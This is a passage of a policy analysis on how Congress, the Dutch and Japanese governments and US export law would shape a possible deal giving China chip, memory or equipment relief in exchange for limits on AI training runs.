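The certifications in Banks's July summary also differ. They cover American supply, foundry capacity, existing rules on users, and remote access. The summary doesn't mention the lead in installed processing power, the only condition a compute limit could have helped to meet.

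### How Congress could review a licence

The House version copies the procedure that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The administration notifies Congress, which then has a fixed period to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If all 100 senators voted, 34 of them could uphold the veto and allow the licence to be issued.

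Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam thinks the more useful review happens earlier and in private. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale weeks before the formal notice, and if a senior member objects, the department generally waits. But in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel despite a committee hold.

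Khawam doubts that this informal system would work for chips, because the system depends on cooperation and the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes it. In a deal with China, each large licence would probably become a public dispute that the president would usually win. The dispute could still damage the deal if it delayed a shipment that China had already earned.

### The defence bill in December 2026

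Supporters attached the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which deals with chip tracking, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. They chose the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported in September that the bill was stuck until after the November elections.

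The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed then increased support for the measures. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three in the final defence bill. The fullest account, *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية (2026), reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the negotiators had made only minor changes. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would last at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Congress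 would get the 30-day window to block other licences.

Even with Scott's approval, both chambers still had to pass the defence bill before the measures became law, and Banks was still urging the Senate to act on 5 December, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The sponsors have lost at a late stage before. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for a defence bill that included Banks's GAIN AI Act. The act would have put American buyers of AI chips ahead of Chinese ones, but House and Senate negotiators later dropped it after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

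This year's measures seem to have survived that stage. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings argues that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. West slightly overstates the pressure on Trump, who vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him within days. Trump also says he wants to keep Blackwell chips from China, so he may not object much to an 18-month ban.

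The Democrats' victories in the November midterms probably help supporters of tighter controls, though less than if the issue were partisan. The Republican-chaired House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its version by 42 votes to 2. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, backs all three measures and wants legislation, rather than talks with Beijing, to set chip policy. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in September that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls".

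If the defence bill failed before the new Congress met in January, the measures would lapse, but their supporters could reintroduce them in the new Congress, which would have more Democrats. Those new members would also judge any chip deal that Trump signed in 2027. Republicans wouldn't necessarily be easier to persuade. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Scott, at the hearing he chaired on 3 December, said the door on advanced chips for China should be shut and locked, and "the key must be thrown away".

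### How a law could weaken or strengthen the offer

If Trump signed the defence bill in late December, the ban would keep Blackwell-class chips out of any deal until about June 2028. He could promise to ask Congress for an exception, but China would have no reason to make concessions in return. China might also prefer to wait. It would know when the ban could end, and that Trump would then have about seven months left in office.

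A law can also help a negotiator by ruling out deals for smaller concessions, like those over magnets and soybeans. Suppose Congress allowed relief on memory or advanced chips only after inspectors had confirmed a Chinese compute limit. If Beijing then offered more magnets, the American negotiator could truthfully answer that the president had no power to accept. Beijing clearly cares about these laws, since it denounced the three measures in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

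The same law could make the American promise firmer by requiring BIS to issue the licences while China complied, which current law only allows it to do. A new president who disliked the deal would then have to get Congress to change the law, or claim that China had cheated and cite evidence.

The April bill does none of this. Its conditions concern who buys the chips and whether Americans have enough, and its ban on the best chips makes no exception if China accepts compute limits. Khawam would rather have Congress review sales of those chips too, because a flat ban can survive through inertia after the reasons for it have gone. A conditional law would need an exception for a deal that nobody has negotiated yet, and the current Congress would be hard to persuade to pass such a law.

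An older American law of this type has a mixed record. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet Union cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 rather than accept the condition. China got a waiver from 1980, but it had to be renewed every year until Congress voted in 2000 to make normal terms permanent. Chinese officials therefore have long experience of American relief that depends on an annual decision in Washington, and they worked hard to end that dependence.

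### The Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for an American exit is the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The other parties were Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran could keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it to at most 3.67 percent, far below the level needed for a bomb.

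On 8 May 2018, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal and reimpose its sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the deal's main limits, except that it slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016. The day after Trump's announcement, the agency's head confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, because some limits would expire and the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

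Good verification therefore did not protect the sanctions relief Iran had been promised. A future president could likewise leave a compute deal by arguing that it let Huawei grow or didn't account for better algorithms, even if every inspection in China had gone well.

The Iran deal survived review in Congress with the support of only a minority. President Obama didn't submit it as a treaty, but a 2015 law gave Congress 60 days to review it. In the Senate, 58 senators supported moving to a vote on disapproving the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The next president faced little resistance in Congress when he left it. Relief for China that depended on 34 friendly senators would be similarly vulnerable.

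After the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in stages. It kept very little of the promised relief. Iran Air had ordered 180 jets from Boeing and Airbus, but only three had arrived when the United States revoked the licences. China would keep the chips and memory it had already received, but the United States could block later purchases, as it did with the rest of Iran Air's order.

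### Ways to make the promise firmer

A treaty would carry the most prestige, but it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. It is also easier to leave than to join. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, and President Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Neither president asked the Senate. China could use the notice period to take delivery of a few more batches of chips, provided that the treaty required licences to continue until the period ended.

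An authorizing statute would be harder for a later president to escape, because undoing it would take another law. Passing it would require ordinary majorities, though in practice 60 votes in the Senate. The statute would have to prevent a hostile administration from delaying licences, perhaps by having them take effect automatically after a deadline. It would also have to bar the president from using emergency economic powers to block the same shipments. The obstacle is getting it through Congress, where the most popular chip bill of the year would cancel licences.

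Washington could instead deliver goods before China takes its next step, so that China wouldn't have to rely on a later administration to keep the promise. The United States would then bear the risk that China doesn't follow through, so this makes sense only for small amounts, such as one quarter's supply of memory chips.

Escrow would divide the risk more evenly. A custodian in a third country could hold, say, 500,000 stacks of memory, which is six months' supply under the illustrative schedule. At Epoch AI's price, these would cost between $120 million and $180 million, depending on the type, a small sum for a deal of this importance. If inspectors found a serious breach by China, the custodian would send the stacks back. If Washington quit without such a finding, the custodian would release them to Huawei, which would then have six months' supply while it adjusted.

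BIS claims authority over the re-export of many goods made with American technology, so it would have to license the release before the stacks went into storage. The host country would also have to be willing to release them even if Washington changed its mind, which few US allies would want to do. Finished chips are less suited to escrow because they fall behind newer models in storage. Prepayment is simpler but protects China less, because if Washington cancelled the sale, Chinese companies could recover their money but would not get the compute.

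Automatic reinstatement of the controls, often called snapback, mainly reassures Washington, and it could win support from some members of Congress who expect China to cheat. The Iran deal had a strong form of snapback, in which any party could complain to the UN Security Council of serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly all the other Council members rejected the attempt. Britain, France and Germany used it successfully in 2025.

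The US promise of relief would be weaker if either government could suspend the deal alone, because a new president could use that power to leave. A compute deal could instead require inspectors to find a violation before the US withdrew relief, and give China an equivalent right to suspend its own commitments. If Washington stopped issuing export licences and the inspectors had found no violation, China's limit on training runs would lapse too. A president who wanted to stop the chip exports would then have to accept larger Chinese training runs.

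## Why equipment relief needs allied consent

Even with the full support of Congress, a president couldn't send China a lithography machine from ASML, because the Dutch government would also have to license the export. The illustrative schedule avoids this problem by leaving chipmaking equipment out, but Beijing may well ask for it.

In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes machines that coat, etch and clean silicon wafers, and Nikon and Canon make lithography machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Japan and South Korea can require licences for exports from their territory, as can the Netherlands and Taiwan, where TSMC is based.

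Washington could on its own license machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. But a chip production line needs equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. If the Netherlands refused to license lithography machines, American etching machines would help China only on lines that already had enough lithography machines.

### How US rules reach foreign-made goods

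A foreign product can fall under US export rules if it contains enough controlled American parts. For goods going to China, the threshold is usually 25 percent of the product's value. A €50 million machine with €5 million of these parts is at 10 percent, so it would normally be exempt. But BIS can set the threshold at zero for particular goods, and then a single controlled part brings the product under the rules.

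The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that a foreign company makes with American technology, software or machines. BIS used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The rule also lets the United States control HBM from South Korea, because Korean factories depend on American equipment.

US export controls can also reach ASML, because it makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. So far Washington has mostly refrained from using this power. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export-compliance software, the United States warned its allies in July 2024 that it might extend the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept shipping to China. Japan and the Netherlands objected, and Washington exempted their companies from the restrictions that followed.

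Washington can use these rules to block a sale, because it can fine a foreign company that ignores them or cut it off from American parts. But it can't use them to make Dutch officials license a sale.

Other governments can also obstruct the American rules. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of foreign laws that reach into Europe, though he wouldn't say which he might use (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). He also described a Chinese decree that allows China to take countermeasures against such laws and to list foreign organisations that help enforce them. ASML could therefore face American penalties for repairing a machine in China and Chinese penalties for refusing.

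### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The United States restricted its own equipment exports in October 2022 and reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. *Export Control Guide for Semiconductor Equipment Makers* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon and Canon among the companies that have had to add compliance staff.

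The Dutch controls took effect in September 2023 and covered ASML's newer immersion machines, which print finer patterns by projecting light through a film of water. ASML has never shipped its more advanced extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

In October 2023 BIS set the American-parts threshold at zero for some older immersion lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so any American parts in them brought them under US export controls. The Netherlands introduced its own licence for those machines in September 2024, which moved the decision from Washington to The Hague. In 2025 the Dutch government extended its licensing to some measuring and inspection equipment.

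The allies' rules still differ from the American ones. Dutch policy doesn't single out China, and officials judge each application on its merits, with national security as the deciding factor, according to the parliamentary exchange *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026). The United States presumes denial for many Chinese buyers. It also restricts almost anything American, including maintenance, that would help a Chinese factory make advanced chips, while the allies mainly control listed machines.

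Neither ally appears close to removing these differences. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said on 4 December 2026 that existing rules made further American legislation unnecessary, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). Japan's current control list dates from 14 February 2026. TIMEWELL describes pending amendments, but the change it cites only renames a type of oscilloscope.

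### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act, which congressional negotiators have agreed to put in the defence bill, is meant to close these gaps. Its supporters argue that China can buy from allied suppliers what American companies may not sell. The texts from April 2026 are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Under both, allies would have to:

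- license "chokepoint" machines for anywhere in China, and normally refuse;
- normally refuse to license other equipment and parts for Chinese factories that make advanced chips;
- require licences for servicing equipment in those factories.

A chokepoint machine is one that China can't yet make in volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The House text defines servicing to include repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Both versions make exceptions for existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's.

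| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 60 days | 90 days |
| Default for licences | Presumption of denial | Denial |
| After an ally weakens its controls | US controls return within 60 days | US controls return within 60 days |

The deadline in the defence bill's version is 150 days, according to press reports. If an ally missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment, either directly or by restricting essential parts. The House text mentions deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint.

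The act would also make equipment relief harder for Washington to offer. Neither April text has an exception for a deal with China. Officials would have to certify to Congress every year that licences for the restricted equipment faced a policy of denial, which they couldn't honestly do if they had promised China a regular supply. The House text would allow occasional approvals under its presumption of denial, and would expire after five years.

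Under the House text, an ally could even be penalised for helping, because a lenient licensing practice can count as weakening a control. If the Netherlands licensed machines at Washington's request, American officials might have to reimpose their own controls on Dutch equipment. They could avoid this by not formally finding that the Dutch had weakened a control, but a licence that depends on officials withholding that finding is a poor basis for a long agreement.

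The timing is awkward too. If Trump signed the act in late December, the 150-day period would end in late May 2027. Under the illustrative schedule, Washington would then be forcing allies to tighten their controls while American inspectors were making their first visits to Chinese data centres.

The Dutch have objected mainly to losing control of their own policy. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed (Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). In early December the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. It warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien* (2026). The cabinet then decided to send its own letter.

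### If Washington offers relief

Suppose Washington promised China 20 ASML immersion machines a year in return for a limit on training runs. BIS would drop any American restriction on the sale, but ASML would still need licences from the Dutch government. Dutch officials would ask who would use the machines and whether the chips they made could help China's armed forces, and they couldn't answer either question from a Chinese promise about training runs.

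The Netherlands could therefore refuse even if it supported the compute limit. Dutch ministers say they share their partners' concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. They would probably find it easier to approve more exports of the older machines than to allow exports of extreme ultraviolet machines for the first time.

ASML would like to sell more to China, which provided 33 percent of its revenue in 2025. The company expected that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, even though the MATCH Act had not passed. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions push Chinese competitors to develop their own tools faster (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

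But relief might not bring all the customers back. Japan's five largest equipment makers sold 10 percent less to China in the financial year that ended in March 2026, their first such decline. Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that attributes the drop to Beijing's promotion of Chinese suppliers. The article, from a Chinese state newspaper, also quotes Chinese experts who blame Japan's controls. If Chinese factories have already switched to domestic tools, the allies would take the security risk but regain only some of the sales they lost.

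An ally might also want compensation for those lost sales. Cash seems unlikely, since nobody knows how much China would have bought without the controls. The Netherlands could instead ask Washington to exempt Dutch companies from the MATCH Act or to guarantee that American competitors wouldn't get licences first. An exemption would need Congress's approval, so the president couldn't deliver it alone if the Dutch made it a condition of their consent.

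Japan has its own trade dispute with China. Its trade ministry, METI, has demanded that China withdraw export controls announced on 6 January 2026 that specifically target Japan. In February, China added an export control list and a watch list. Japan protested again in September, over Chinese measures that would limit Japanese exports of an important chipmaking chemical (ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026)). Japan could reasonably refuse to license more machines until China withdrew some of these restrictions, and the US–China deal would then depend on the dispute between Japan and China.

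Sales give both allies a reason to accept relief, but I wouldn't count on that alone. A Dutch government that resents American orders to restrict exports may also resent learning that Washington has promised Dutch machines to Beijing. Washington would do better to ask both governments before making the offer, even though that would slow the talks and increase the risk of leaks.

### If Washington wants the controls back

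Restoring equipment controls after a Chinese breach would be harder, because allied companies would have to give up the same business a second time. By then, they might have hired staff and expanded production to meet Chinese orders. Stopping maintenance could also expose them to breach-of-contract claims, a risk Dutch members of parliament have raised about the MATCH Act.

The original controls suggest how long this could take. Japan's rules took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch rules took almost 11 months. Chinese companies used the time to stock up, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 percent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. In the example of 20 machines a year, an 11-month delay would let China receive about 18 more machines after breaking the agreement, even without a rush of orders.

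The allies would also have to believe that China had cheated. In 2023 they could judge for themselves whether a lithography machine was dangerous. After a breach, they would depend on evidence from inspections they might not have taken part in, and Beijing could offer them large orders as an incentive to doubt that evidence. They might also disagree about the remedy, because a training run that exceeds the limit doesn't make a chipmaking machine more dangerous than it was when they licensed it.

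The House and Senate texts both contain a partial answer, a duty to reimpose American controls within 60 days if an ally weakens its own. A similar duty could apply after a Chinese breach. But Washington would then be enforcing its deal with China by threatening its allies, who might respond by refusing to take part in the relief at all.

It would be better for the Netherlands and Japan to license a few months' deliveries at a time and agree in advance not to renew the licences after a serious breach. They would need seats on the body that decides whether one has occurred. Governments can also cancel licences they have already granted, as the Netherlands did for some ASML shipments at the start of 2024. These measures would not recover the machines China already had.

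### Which offers Washington can make alone

| Offer | Consent needed to grant it | Consent needed to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished American chips | None from allies | None |
| Rented computing | None, if the host country allows the data centre | None |
| HBM | Probably no new Korean licence, but a supplier has to agree to sell | None |
| American equipment | None from allies | None |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment | A licence from the country concerned | That country's, unless Washington extends its own rules |
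| Foundry access for Huawei | A Taiwanese permit and TSMC's agreement | None |

Because H200s pass through the United States for testing, American officials control the last export to China directly.

Chinese companies could stockpile high-bandwidth memory until the American controls took effect, so the South Korean government doesn't seem to have been blocking sales. If the United States lifted those controls, Samsung or SK Hynix could probably resume sales unless South Korea imposed its own restrictions. They might still prefer other customers while memory is scarce.

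Foundry access is more difficult because Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to supply them. Taiwan would have a security reason to refuse permits, since better chips for Huawei could also help China's armed forces.

HBM is therefore a more practical offer than foreign equipment, because Washington could probably supply it without another government's permission and cut it off without asking allies to change their laws.
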